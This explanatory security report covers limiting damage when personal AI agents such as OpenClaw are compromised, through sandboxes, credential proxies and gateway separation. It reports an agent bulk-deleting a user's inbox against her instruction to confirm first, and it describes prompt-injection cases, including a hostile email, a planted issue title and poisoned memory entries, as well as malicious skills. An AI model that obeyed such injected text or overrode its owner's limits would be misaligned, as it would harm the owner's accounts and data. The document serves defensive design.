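# Limiting the damage when a personal AI agent is compromised: isolating the agent, its messaging channels and its credentials

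## What a personal agent holds and how it can fail

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to act on one person's behalf. When its owner sends a chat message, the agent can search a mailbox, move a calendar entry, edit a file or run a command. An always-on agent runs continuously on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine. It keeps connections to messaging services open, stores past conversations, and can start work without the owner present, either on a schedule or when an email arrives. To do all this, it needs credentials, such as passwords, tokens, keys and saved login sessions, which prove the right to use an account. Anyone who takes over the agent can therefore do some of what its owner can do. How much they can do depends largely on how the agent's builders divided it into separate parts.

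The best-known agent of this kind is OpenClaw, which is free and open-source. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger wrote it as a weekend project and released it in November 2025. According to the software consultancy Thoughtworks, it started as a way to reach a coding agent through WhatsApp. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. In February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to place the project under a foundation. That foundation, an American non-profit with a small paid staff, now runs OpenClaw. Its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan, and Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions. When OpenClaw announced the foundation in mid-2026, it reported growth of 4.5 million new agents a week.

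### From a message to an action

Suppose the owner messages the agent on WhatsApp, asking it to find the dentist's last email and confirm the appointment. WhatsApp is the channel, the messaging service through which people reach the agent. A channel adapter on the agent's machine receives the message. A WhatsApp voice note and a Slack text have nothing in common at the protocol level. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the adapter converts each into a common format with a sender, a body, attachments and some details about the channel. OpenClaw uses the Baileys library for WhatsApp and grammY for Telegram.

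The adapter passes the message to the gateway, the long-running program at the centre of the system. In OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single gateway handles every messaging connection, and nothing else on the machine opens a WhatsApp session. The gateway first checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. By default, it sends an unknown sender a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves. If the sender is allowed, the gateway finds the right session, which is one conversation with its own history, and queues the work so that two runs in the same session cannot interfere with each other.

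Next the software assembles the model's input. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists what goes into the standing instructions: a base prompt, text about the installed skills (add-ons of instructions and code that give the agent new abilities) and a set of context files. The software adds the conversation so far and the new message. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider, which bills the owner through an API key. It returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request, for instance to search the mailbox for "dentist". Ordinary code, not the model, checks that the request has the right form and runs the tool, which uses a stored credential to reach the account, here Gmail. The result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which the gateway sends out through the adapter. A copy of the exchange stays on disk.

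The check covers only the form of a request, so a correctly formed request to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger passes, just as a search for the dentist does. A run can also be long, since OpenClaw's default setting gives each attempt by a model up to 48 hours.

### One user account for everything

In the usual initial setup, one operating-system user runs the agent loop, the channel connections and the shell (the program that executes commands), and also holds the credentials. OpenClaw's maintainers call this arrangement a "single trust envelope". Operating systems grant access mainly by user, so two programs that run as the same user can normally read each other's files. Marking a file of tokens as private keeps out other people with a login on the machine, but not a command that the agent runs, because that command runs as the user who owns the file.

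Such a command can reach a lot of sensitive data. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists what the program's folder holds. This includes the saved WhatsApp session, the logins for model providers, a configuration file that may include tokens, and OAuth tokens, which are strings that a service issues so that a program can use an account without knowing its password. The folder also holds transcripts, which can contain private messages, file contents, command output and any secret someone pasted into a chat.

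OpenClaw's sandboxing, which confines commands to a restricted environment, is off by default. Commands run on the host, the computer and user account where the agent is installed, without requiring approval. OpenClaw's maintainers defend this as an intentional choice for a single trusted owner, and the software can be configured to run commands away from the accounts. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme *Risky Business*, told Krebs on Security (2026) that far too many people install the agent on personal devices with no isolation. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a count, but it is consistent with the defaults.

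*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the current state of agent security to early personal computing, when powerful features arrived years before the protections around them. For each part of an agent, the paper names the safeguard that ordinary computer systems have developed. Skills inherit all of the agent's privileges, whereas installed applications have sandboxes. The agent also mixes the owner's request, the skills' instructions and the contents of files in a single model input, without the separation that operating systems keep between the memory of different processes.

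### Prompt injection and borrowed authority

That mixing makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if the owner had given them. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything the model reads ends up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. In his example, an attacker emails the assistant to say that its owner wants all password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox.

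OpenClaw's maintainers write that prompt injection remains unsolved and can reach an agent even if only its owner can message it, because emails, web pages and attachments can also contain malicious instructions. Filters that detect attacks help somewhat, but Willison is unimpressed by vendors who advertise catching 95% of them, since attackers can rephrase an attack as many times as they like and need to succeed only once.

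In a January 2026 case, a prompt injection helped an attacker get OpenClaw installed with full system access on thousands of machines whose users had not asked for it. Krebs on Security, drawing on an account by the security firm grith.ai, reports that the attacker opened an issue in the public code repository of Cline, an AI coding assistant. The issue's title contained an instruction to install a package, and an AI workflow that sorted incoming issues read it. The attacker also needed several other flaws to get the malicious package into an official Cline release.

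Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule for spotting agents from which an attacker can steal data this way. Such an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some means of communicating outward. It can therefore read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it away. Thoughtworks observes that read and write access to one inbox gives an agent all three. The rule covers only theft, and an agent with no way to send anything out could still follow an injected instruction to delete files.

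A much older idea from computer security, the principle of least privilege, bears on the same problem. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set down the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. This does little to restrict a personal agent as a whole, because the owner may ask for anything and the agent therefore needs close to all of the owner's permissions. The principle becomes useful once the agent is divided into parts with different jobs. For instance, the code that receives Telegram messages doesn't need the Gmail token.

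The other idea is the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Unlike ordinary users, the compiler had permission to update the system's billing file. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain what happens when a user names the billing file. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and the operating system did not check which one the request relied on.

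An agent that obeys a hostile email uses its own access on the sender's behalf, like the compiler in Norm Hardy's "The Confused Deputy". The sender cannot open the owner's mailbox, but the agent can, and Gmail receives a valid request with a valid token.

### Blast radius as reachability

The blast radius of a component is everything that an attacker or a malfunction can read, change or spend once that component has failed. To define this precisely, we can draw the system as a directed graph. Each component or account is a node, such as an adapter, the gateway, the model, a skill, a stored file, Gmail or WhatsApp. An arrow runs from node u to node v when whoever controls u can read or use v. The blast radius of a failed node f is the set R(f), which contains f and every node reachable from f by following arrows.

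Saltzer and Schroeder used "domain" for the objects that somebody can access directly at a given moment. In the graph, those objects are one step away along the arrows. The blast radius also includes everything reachable through further steps, which are easy to overlook because many of them run outside the owner's computer. Removing one path to an asset does not protect it while another remains. Suppose an owner worried about source code removes the GitHub token from the agent but leaves Gmail connected. If GitHub resets passwords by email and asks for nothing more, an arrow still runs from Gmail to GitHub, and the code stays inside the blast radius. A second login factor that the agent cannot reach would cut that arrow.

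The loss from a failure is then a sum over the reachable nodes:

L(f) = Σ [h(v) + c(v)], over every v in R(f)

Here h(v) is the immediate harm when an attacker reaches v, such as money spent, messages read or files deleted. c(v) is how hard it is to replace v afterwards, which ranges from a minute's work for some tokens to impossible for a private conversation. Each asset counts once, however many paths lead to it.

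An attacker who can read an agent's token can copy it and keep using it elsewhere after the owner has repaired the agent. If the attacker can only make the agent use the token, access ends when the attacker loses control of the agent, and the owner may not need to replace anything. The immediate harm can be just as large in both cases.

The formula gives the loss if f fails but leaves out the probability of that failure. Calculating an expected loss would require that probability, which nobody can estimate well for prompt injection. OpenClaw's maintainers similarly advise assuming that attackers can manipulate the model and designing the system to limit what a manipulated model can reach.

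A personal agent can cause damage without an attacker. In February 2026, OpenClaw began bulk-deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, even though Yue had told it to confirm before acting. Orders sent from a phone did not stop it, and Yue had to run to the computer. The instruction to confirm was text in the model's input and did not restrict the agent's access to the inbox.

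When all of the agent's components run under one operating-system user, an attacker who compromises one of them can reach almost all the others, so the damage is nearly the same whichever one is compromised first.

### An example owner and four failures

Consider one owner with a laptop and an agent that runs on it. The agent holds the following.

| Asset | What the agent holds | What the owner wants from it |
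|---|---|---|
| Laptop | The owner's user account | Work with files, run commands |
| Main Gmail account | An OAuth token | Read, sort and send mail |
| WhatsApp | The session file of a linked device, a second device joined to the owner's account | Read and answer chats |
| Telegram | The token of a bot that the owner created | Give the agent orders from a phone |
| Slack | A workspace token | Follow and post in work channels |
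| GitHub | An access token | Read and change source code |
| Model provider | An API key | Run the model, at the owner's expense |

Four things go wrong for this owner, each on a separate occasion.

In Failure A, a stranger sends a hostile email to the Gmail address. The agent reads it while sorting the inbox, and the model follows an instruction hidden in the text. No software has malfunctioned in the usual sense, and OpenClaw's maintainers normally close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy, a sandbox or some other enforced limit. In the graph, the failed node is the model, and the attacker first gains access to the tools the model is allowed to call.

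Failure B is an exploited bug in one channel adapter. An adapter has to decode a message before anything can check who sent it, so a malformed message can exploit the bug even if the machine's owner has approved no strangers. The attacker's code then runs with the adapter's permissions, without involving the model. It is hard to say how often this happens to adapters in particular. OpenClaw had published 647 security advisories by late August 2026, but that figure covers the whole project, and its maintainers rightly decline to treat it as a safety score. It does show that exploitable bugs in this code are routine.

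In failure C the owner installs a malicious skill that runs code. A skill can look like a page of instructions but also include executable scripts (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*). Niu and colleagues cite more than 1,184 malicious skills found on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. They also tested attacks on three agent platforms with five models, all since superseded. Overall success rates ranged from 20% to 70%, depending on the platform and model. A skill can also carry a plugin, an extension that loads into the gateway's own process. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on every platform without added defences, whatever the model. A better-behaved model could not have helped, because a plugin's code runs without going through the model.

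Failure D is theft of the agent's stored files. The thief might have the laptop, a backup, or a copy made by unrelated malware. The files can also leak over the network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, reported that a misconfigured OpenClaw web interface gave outsiders the complete configuration file, including every credential in it, and that a cursory search found hundreds of such servers online. Krebs on Security, which covered the finding, does not report how many of them had data stolen. The thief does not control a running agent but can still use many of the stolen credentials from any computer. Deleting the originals from the laptop does not disable the copies, which stay valid until the owner revokes them at each service. The owner has no equivalent way to protect private messages in the stolen transcripts.

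## Putting the whole agent on its own machine or in a sandbox

The example owner can keep a compromised agent away from the laptop by running it somewhere else. The agent's gateway, channel adapters, skills, commands, stored conversations and credentials all move with it. In *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers describe OpenClaw as untrusted code with lasting credentials and advise against running it on an ordinary personal or work computer. They recommend a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical device. Cheaper arrangements differ in what enforces the separation and in what an owner tends to let through it.

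### From a second user account to a second computer

The cheapest option is a separate user account for the agent on the same laptop, which is free but makes moving files between accounts a nuisance. If the owner installs OpenClaw from a new account without administrator rights, the operating system blocks the agent's commands from opening the owner's private files. This protection depends on file permissions, so the agent can still read any folder open to every user of the laptop and anything the owner shares with it. Both accounts also share one kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces these permissions. A kernel bug that gives ordinary users administrator rights would let a compromised agent read the owner's private files.

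A container gives the agent its own file system, and the host's kernel hides the rest of the machine from it. The agent can see only the laptop folders that the owner mounts, or makes available inside the container, so mounting the whole home directory exposes nearly everything. Giving the agent control over Docker, the most widely used container software, is even more dangerous. NVIDIA warns that a process with such control can modify files on the host. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises against relying on a basic container alone, because it shares the host's kernel and attackers can escape from it. IMDA gives the same warning about virtual machines, although its reason applies only to containers. A container needs little extra memory, so the main burden is the time the owner spends setting it up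 and keeping it updated.

A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system with its own kernel. The hypervisor, a program that relies on protections built into the processor, keeps that system apart from the host. *Using OpenClaw without getting hacked*, a guide from the security software company DefectDojo, recommends a virtual machine over Docker because an agent tricked into erasing its file system would erase only a virtual disk. Shared folders and a shared clipboard cross the boundary if the owner turns them on. In most default set-ups, the virtual machine can also reach the home network, so code inside it can try to connect to the router's settings page or to a storage drive elsewhere in the house. The second operating system takes up memory and disk space, and the agent stops whenever the host laptop sleeps.

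A rented server keeps running when the laptop is shut, and it has no connection to the home network unless the owner builds one. The owner pays a regular fee and usually has to install the updates. The server is usually a virtual machine, separated from other customers by the hosting company's hypervisor, and the company could technically read its disk. Strangers can also find a server on the public internet more easily than a laptop behind a home router, and Jamieson O'Reilly has reported finding exposed OpenClaw interfaces. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has released a variant called Moltworker. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes it as running OpenClaw in a small virtual machine that disappears when the task ends. Encrypted storage keeps the agent's data between restarts, so anything malicious in that data carries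 over to the next machine.

A separate physical computer, often a Mac mini, shares no kernel, memory or disk with the laptop. It usually shares the home network, so DefectDojo suggests putting it on a guest network, which many home routers keep apart from the main one. Synced accounts are an easier risk to overlook. If the owner signs in to the Mac mini with a personal Apple account, iCloud can copy documents and saved passwords onto it, as can a browser with syncing turned on. An attacker on the Mac mini could then read much of the laptop's contents without connecting to the laptop. The owner also has to buy, power and maintain the machine. It is debatable whether a Mac mini is a stronger boundary than a rented server, which is outside the home network but stores the data on another company's disks.

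### NemoClaw and OpenShell

Any of these boundaries can keep the agent away from the laptop, but as usually installed, none of them restricts where the agent sends data over the internet. NVIDIA's NemoClaw adds that restriction. NVIDIA describes it as an open-source reference stack for running always-on agents inside OpenShell, a separate NVIDIA program that creates sandboxes and enforces their rules. NemoClaw supplies the set-up process and default rules, and installs OpenClaw unless the owner chooses another supported agent, such as Hermes Agent.

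NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* describes a set-up that begins on the host, where a command-line program picks a versioned package containing the sandbox image, access rules and model settings. The program verifies the package's digest, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, and then has OpenShell build the sandbox. All of OpenClaw runs inside the sandbox, including its gateway, adapters and skills. The agent can write to its own directory and a temporary one but can only read the system directories. The Linux kernel enforces these limits and blocks dangerous system calls. To loosen these restrictions, the owner has to recreate the sandbox.

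A control program outside the sandbox manages the network rules and the credentials. NVIDIA calls this program a gateway, but this report calls it the "controller" to distinguish it from the gateway that receives chat messages.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* and NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* together give the path of an outgoing connection:

1. A program in the sandbox opens a connection, and OpenShell's proxy intercepts it.
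2. The proxy learns from the kernel which executable file opened the connection, so a program cannot pass by borrowing another program's name. The proxy also fingerprints the file on first use and refuses the connection if someone has since replaced it.
3. The policy engine compares the destination, the port and the program with a list of permitted combinations. One ready-made set of rules, for example, lets only the program git connect to github.com.
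4. For addresses that the rules mark for inspection, the proxy decrypts each web request and checks its method and path. It can then let the agent read from a service while blocking deletions.
5. If no rule matches, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows it to the owner in a terminal window, where the owner can approve it.

An approval survives restarts and ends only when the owner destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. NVIDIA gives the example of a content delivery network, which hosts files for many unrelated customers. After one approval, the agent can fetch anything on that network for as long as the sandbox exists.

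The owner also chooses a starting set of rules. The default, Balanced, allows access to several sites that distribute software packages and AI models. For always-on assistants that need little outside access, NVIDIA recommends the stricter Restricted tier. A third option, misleadingly named Personal, lets every program in the sandbox connect to any public or private address on ports 80 and 443, which ordinary web traffic uses, without inspection or further approval. Private addresses include devices on the home network. NVIDIA limits this tier to trusted prompts and trusted data, a condition that an agent reading incoming email cannot meet. To leave this tier, the owner has to build a new sandbox.

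OpenShell handles requests to the model separately. In the original design, the agent sends them to a local address, inference.local. OpenShell removes any credential the agent attached, adds the real API key and forwards the request to the provider. In newer releases, the agent can also address several large providers directly, and OpenShell replaces a placeholder with the real key as the request leaves. In either case, an attacker inside the sandbox cannot copy the key, but a hijacked agent can still make requests that the owner pays for. The provider receives the content of each request, including any email the agent has read, unless the owner runs a model locally.

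Other registered credentials work in a similar way. According to NVIDIA's *Credential Storage*, the controller keeps the real values, the sandbox contains only placeholders, and the command-line tool can list the credentials but cannot read them back. Earlier releases kept credentials in a plaintext file on the host, and an upgraded installation may still hold entries there until NemoClaw has verified their migration. Placeholders work for Telegram and Slack tokens, but a WhatsApp session changes while it is in use, so NemoClaw stores it inside the sandbox. An attacker who took over the sandbox could therefore copy the example owner's WhatsApp session, and could use the Telegram token but not copy it. The attacker could also copy a Gmail token that a skill had saved in its own folder, because OpenShell substitutes only the credentials that the owner has registered with it.

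NemoClaw has been in early preview since 16 March 2026, and the newest version in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* is 0.0.140. OpenShell is further along, as NVIDIA has moved it to a stable release schedule with the 0.1 series, now at 0.1.7. According to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, OpenShell can also run sandboxes as small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. NVIDIA intends NemoClaw for one trusted operator on one host. The company acknowledges that the agent, its gateway and the process that supervises them share one user ID inside the sandbox, so a compromised agent can send signals to the other processes or imitate them. An attacker who exploits a channel adapter, as in Failure B, is confined to the sandbox but faces little separation within it.

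### The case for isolating everything

Nous Research, which develops the personal agent Hermes Agent, argues most firmly for putting the whole agent behind one boundary. Its *Hermes Agent Security Policy* states, "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system."

Hermes Agent also asks the owner to approve destructive commands, hides text that looks like a secret, and scans new skills for suspicious instructions. But these checks run inside the agent's own process and examine text that an attacker may have shaped. The shell is a full programming language, so no list of forbidden patterns can cover every way to write a harmful command. Nous Research keeps the checks because they catch honest mistakes, but it does not count a way around them as a security vulnerability.

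Hermes Agent can be set to sandbox only its commands and file operations, but plugins, skills and some other code then stay outside the sandbox. Its developer, Nous Research, therefore supports an agent that reads incoming email or the open web only if the entire process runs in a sandbox. The default setting has no sandbox, so an owner who connects a mailbox without changing that setting has an unsupported setup.

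The benefit is easiest to see in Failure C, the malicious skill. IMDA cites the security company Trend Micro, which found that criminals had disguised Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple users, as OpenClaw skills such as video downloaders and cryptocurrency trackers. On the owner's laptop, such a program could search personal files and copy the browser's saved sessions, which let a thief into websites without a password. It could also wait for the owner to unlock the password manager, which leads to nearly every account the owner has. In a separate environment with no shared folders or synced accounts, the same program finds only what belongs to the agent. This protection doesn't depend on the model behaving well or on anyone having seen the attack before.

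A dedicated machine is also easier to wipe and rebuild. Microsoft tells operators to treat the environment as disposable, reinstall it regularly, and rebuild it at once if the agent behaves oddly. Few people would wipe their everyday laptop on a suspicion, but a machine that contains only the agent can be restored quickly from a backup. According to Microsoft, a backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder captures its working state without credentials, while a backup of the full program folder includes the tokens and needs much more careful storage.

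Restoring a backup of the agent can bring an attack back if the attacker had already planted entries in the agent's long-term memory when the backup was made. IMDA describes an attack that uses two harmless-looking entries. The first tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the second tells it to export any such collection to an external backup. The next time the owner asks for a financial report, the agent leaks the data. An attacker with access to an account may also have authorised another application to use it. That authorisation is stored on the service's servers, so wiping the agent's machine doesn't remove it.

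Nous Research's argument is convincing about what happens inside the agent's computer, but it is too strong as a general rule because a service can enforce its own limits. If the agent's Gmail token permits only reading, Google's servers will reject a request to delete a message, even if the model has been tricked into sending one.

### The accounts move with the agent

Moving the agent off the laptop removes one of the seven rows in the example owner's table. The other six are accounts that stay connected because the agent is of little use without them. The hostile email in Failure A therefore works as well on a Mac mini as on the laptop.

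The formula for the blast radius shows how much isolation saves. Let A be the set of accounts that an attacker can reach through the agent, including any that Gmail can unlock with a password reset. Let B be the laptop and whatever an attacker can reach only through it, and let B′ be the contents of the new environment apart from those accounts. Write ℓ(v) for h(v) + c(v), the immediate harm plus the difficulty of replacement. If the attacker can reach everything on the machine, then:

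Loss before the move = Σ ℓ(v) over A + Σ ℓ(v) over B

Loss after the move = Σ ℓ(v) over A + Σ ℓ(v) over B′

The first sum is the same in both lines. An owner who keeps client files on the laptop and connects the agent only to a shopping list gets nearly all the possible benefit from the move, while one whose important information is mostly in a single mailbox gets much less. If careless syncing enlarges B′ until it resembles B, the owner has paid for a second computer with little benefit.

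OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's email even though the agent was already on its own machine, a Mac mini according to Yue's post as quoted in Fortune (2026). According to Yue's explanation in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the instruction to ask for approval was lost during context compaction, in which the software condenses the older part of a conversation that has grown too long for the model's input. Reports disagree about the damage. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that Yue lost more than 200 messages from her primary inbox, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete.

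The separate computer could protect the files on Yue's other devices, but the inbox was not stored on them, and the agent had permission to change it and did. The headline of PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* attributes the incident to a "rookie error", but Yue works in AI safety, and most owners know less about how these systems fail.

Distance from the Mac mini may even have made the agent harder to stop, since Yue had to get to the machine to end the agent's process. IMDA recommends a kill switch that the agent cannot reach or change. For an owner away from home, that could be a remote login that shuts the machine down, or the mail provider's page for revoking an application's access. Both work from a phone if the owner has set up the login or found the page beforehand.

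### What isolation was meant to protect

A defender of isolation can reply that it was never meant to protect accounts the owner had handed over to the agent. Nous Research explicitly takes this position, and does not accept a report as a vulnerability if the agent only did what its chosen form of isolation permits. The policy exists partly to decide which bug reports the developers must act on, so they have a reason to define their responsibility narrowly, but the distinction is still sound. Isolating the machine did not fail in Yue's case, because the agent never broke out of it.

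Microsoft recommends combining the separate machine with dedicated credentials and non-sensitive data, so that the agent uses accounts made only for it. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, the security company Sophos similarly considers OpenClaw safe only in a disposable sandbox without access to sensitive data. If owners follow this advice in full, the objection about accounts largely disappears, because the accounts in the sandbox contain little worth stealing.

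Most owners of personal agents cannot follow this advice in full. An owner can safely give an agent a new, empty mailbox, but an agent with only that mailbox cannot find the dentist's email in the owner's real one. The advice therefore works for a trial or for a narrow job such as monitoring public web pages. It offers much less to someone who wants help with private correspondence, which is the ordinary reason for having a personal agent. IMDA writes that a personal assistant needs broad access to data to be helpful, and that owners should accept the resulting risk deliberately. Microsoft concludes that for most environments the right decision may be not to deploy OpenClaw at all.

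Government agencies have recognised the same difficulty. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, a guide written with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for organisations rather than private owners. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, the New Zealand agency's page for the guide, lists integrations with other systems among the sources of risk, alongside the agent's components and behaviour. One reason, according to Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning*, is that information flows constantly between AI and other systems, which blurs the usual boundaries between networks and applications and makes AI risks harder to isolate. A personal agent connected to six outside services has this problem on a small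 scale.

Network rules can protect some of what the machine boundary leaves exposed. An inspecting proxy such as OpenShell's can restrict what the agent does with an account as well as which addresses it contacts. Suppose an agent uses the Gmail API and the proxy allows only read requests. Deletion uses a different kind of request, so the proxy would block it even if the model had lost the instruction to ask first. The agent also couldn't send, archive or label mail unless the owner approved a narrower exception for each.

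Such rules protect data less well against theft than against deletion. NVIDIA warns that every permitted address is a possible route for stolen data, because the agent can send files, credentials or past conversations there. A rule that checks only the address allows an attacker's use of a service as well as the owner's. If the agent may send mail, an attacker can use the approved mail service to send out stolen data.

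## Keeping accounts in a gateway and running commands elsewhere

Running the whole agent in a virtual machine keeps a malicious skill away from the owner's laptop, but the skill still runs in the same virtual machine as the Telegram token and the WhatsApp session. OpenClaw's maintainers raise this objection to designs with a single outer boundary, and their alternative is to split the agent. The gateway keeps the channel connections, the credentials and the rules about what the agent may do. Commands run in a container or on another machine, and neither holds lasting credentials.

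It makes sense to separate commands from the gateway because nobody knows in advance what the commands will do. The gateway runs code its developers wrote, whereas the model may have just written a command after reading a stranger's email. Running commands elsewhere keeps them from reaching the gateway's files. The gateway still controls the commands, since it starts the sandbox and gives it work.

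### One command in OpenClaw

Suppose the owner asks the agent to add up a folder of invoices, and the model responds with a tool call that runs a short script. A setting in the gateway determines whether the script runs on the gateway's own machine (the default), in a sandbox, or on a paired node, which is another computer the owner has linked to the gateway.

If the owner has turned sandboxing on, the gateway sends the script to a container. OpenClaw uses Docker unless the owner chooses Podman (a similar program), a remote machine or NVIDIA's OpenShell. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the default Docker and Podman profile has no network, so the script cannot upload the invoices or download more code. The root file system is read-only, which stops the script from replacing the container's own programs. The container has no Linux capabilities, the separate permissions that make up an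 administrator's powers. The script runs as an ordinary user rather than as root, the administrator account, which limits what an attacker can do if the container software has a bug.

The script needs the invoices, so the owner has to mount the folder that contains them. OpenClaw refuses to mount certain credential and system folders, and no setting overrides this. It checks the folder's path before and after following any symbolic links (entries that point to another location), so that a harmless-looking path cannot lead to the credentials.

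While a sandbox is active, the model cannot send even one command to the host. If the configuration calls for a sandbox and none exists, the command fails. In that situation Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, though a setting can make it stop instead. Failing is the better choice for an always-on agent, because its owner may not be there to see a warning.

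When the script finishes, the gateway puts its output into the model's input, so a malicious program in the container could print instructions for the model. The container keeps the program from reading the Gmail token, but the model could still send an email through a tool that uses the token if it follows those instructions.

The container also has to work as intended. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 39 concerned the container boundary, and two of those were critical. The paper attributes the container advisories to OpenClaw not enforcing isolation itself, which meant the strength of the isolation depended entirely on how the container software was set up.

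### A machine for one session

OpenClaw can also send a session's coding work to a cloud worker, a rented machine that exists only for that session. The worker connects to the gateway, which accepts a short, fixed list of calls from it. The worker can request responses from the model, add to the transcript, and use the tools the gateway has issued for the current turn. It cannot change the gateway's settings.

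For each assignment, the gateway creates a new credential that expires after ten minutes. It stores only a hash of the credential, which nobody can practically reverse, so a thief who copied the gateway's records could not impersonate the worker. Only one worker can own a session at a time. If an old worker reconnects after another has taken over, the gateway refuses its work.

Requests to the model normally pass through the gateway, which holds the API key and rejects requests for any model other than the one assigned. The gateway keeps the full transcript, while the worker receives only a limited part of the conversation and stores no copy. An attacker who took over the worker could read the code and the current part of the conversation and run up some model charges, but could not copy the key.

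If the owner requires approval for commands, each human approval allows one exact command to run once in one folder. Just before running the command, the worker checks again that the command and folder match the approval.

GitHub is an exception. The worker has no permanent GitHub credential, but OpenClaw's *Cloud worker security model* explains that the gateway gives it the shared GitHub access token for each turn. Any process running as the worker's user can read that token, including background commands from earlier turns. OpenClaw relies on the cloud provider's firewall to restrict outbound traffic, so unless the owner sets limits there, an attacker on the worker can send the token elsewhere and use it until it expires or the owner revokes it. The attacker can therefore reach the example owner's source code, though not the Gmail token. Running OpenAI's Codex coding agent from the gateway,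 and using the remote machine only for its commands, avoids this exposure when publishing code because the gateway publishes the changes itself and keeps the token.

### The limits OpenClaw publishes

Sandboxing and command approval are both off by default, so these protections do nothing for an owner who doesn't change the settings. OpenClaw has one command that shows where the agent's commands will run and another that checks the configuration for weaknesses.

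OpenClaw's *Security trust model* tells owners to treat anyone who can modify the gateway's files as a trusted operator. In a default installation, any command the agent runs can modify those files, so a single injected command could change the rules for all later commands.

Turning on approvals helps less than it may appear to. OpenClaw's maintainers describe approvals as a check on the operator's intentions and recommend sandboxing where an owner needs a strong boundary. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 77 advisories to the part of OpenClaw that decides which commands may run, and trace the problem to the assumption that software can identify a command from its text. For example, BusyBox packs many standard tools into one program, so a rule that permits the program by name does not determine which tool will run.

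OpenClaw supports only one trust boundary per gateway, so each gateway should serve one person or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent can direct it to use its tools. If the owner in the example lets a colleague instruct the agent in Slack, that colleague can use the owner's Gmail through it. OpenClaw has settings that limit how much of one conversation is available in another, but its maintainers recommend separate gateways for people who do not trust each other, ideally under separate users or on separate computers.

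Finally, plugins run without a sandbox in the gateway's process, and OpenClaw's channel adapters are plugins too. An exploited adapter (Failure B) or a plugin installed by a malicious skill (one form of Failure C) therefore already runs inside the gateway, so running commands elsewhere does not contain it. OpenClaw can restrict plugins to a permitted list and fix their versions, which makes a bad plugin less likely to get in but does not limit what it can reach once loaded.

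### Why a failed gateway exposes everything

The gateway can use every account, start every sandbox and change every rule, so its blast radius is almost the whole system. Dividing the agent reduces the loss from a malicious command without reducing the loss from a compromised gateway. If we count only these two failures and treat them as separate events:

Expected loss = p(command) × L(command) + p(gateway) × L(gateway)

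Here p is the probability of each failure over some period. Running commands outside the gateway makes L(command) much smaller but doesn't change L(gateway), so the benefit depends on how often the gateway itself fails.

Nobody has measured that probability, but evidence suggests that gateway flaws are common. Suwansathit and colleagues assign 121 of their 470 advisories to the gateway's connection interface, more than to any other part. Of the 121, seven were critical and 47 were high severity. A compromised gateway that uses Docker can also threaten the rest of the computer. In the setup described in OpenClaw's sandboxing guide, as shipped in June 2026, the gateway starts containers through Docker's control socket, the kind of access that NVIDIA warns about.

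A flaw from early 2026, CVE-2026-25253, shows how a gateway failure can undo the other protections. OpenClaw's control page, which the owner opens in a browser to manage the gateway, accepted a gateway address from a link without checking it. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail*, the entry in the American vulnerability database, says the software then connected automatically and sent a token. An owner who clicked a malicious link could therefore give an attacker the token that controls the gateway. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

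According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an attacker with the token could control the gateway, change its sandbox and tool rules, and then run commands on the victim's machine. Gateways that accepted connections only from their own computer were vulnerable too, because the victim's browser was on that computer. A virtual machine around the whole agent would still have protected the files on the owner's laptop, because its limits can't be changed through the gateway's settings. The attacker would still have had access to the connected accounts.

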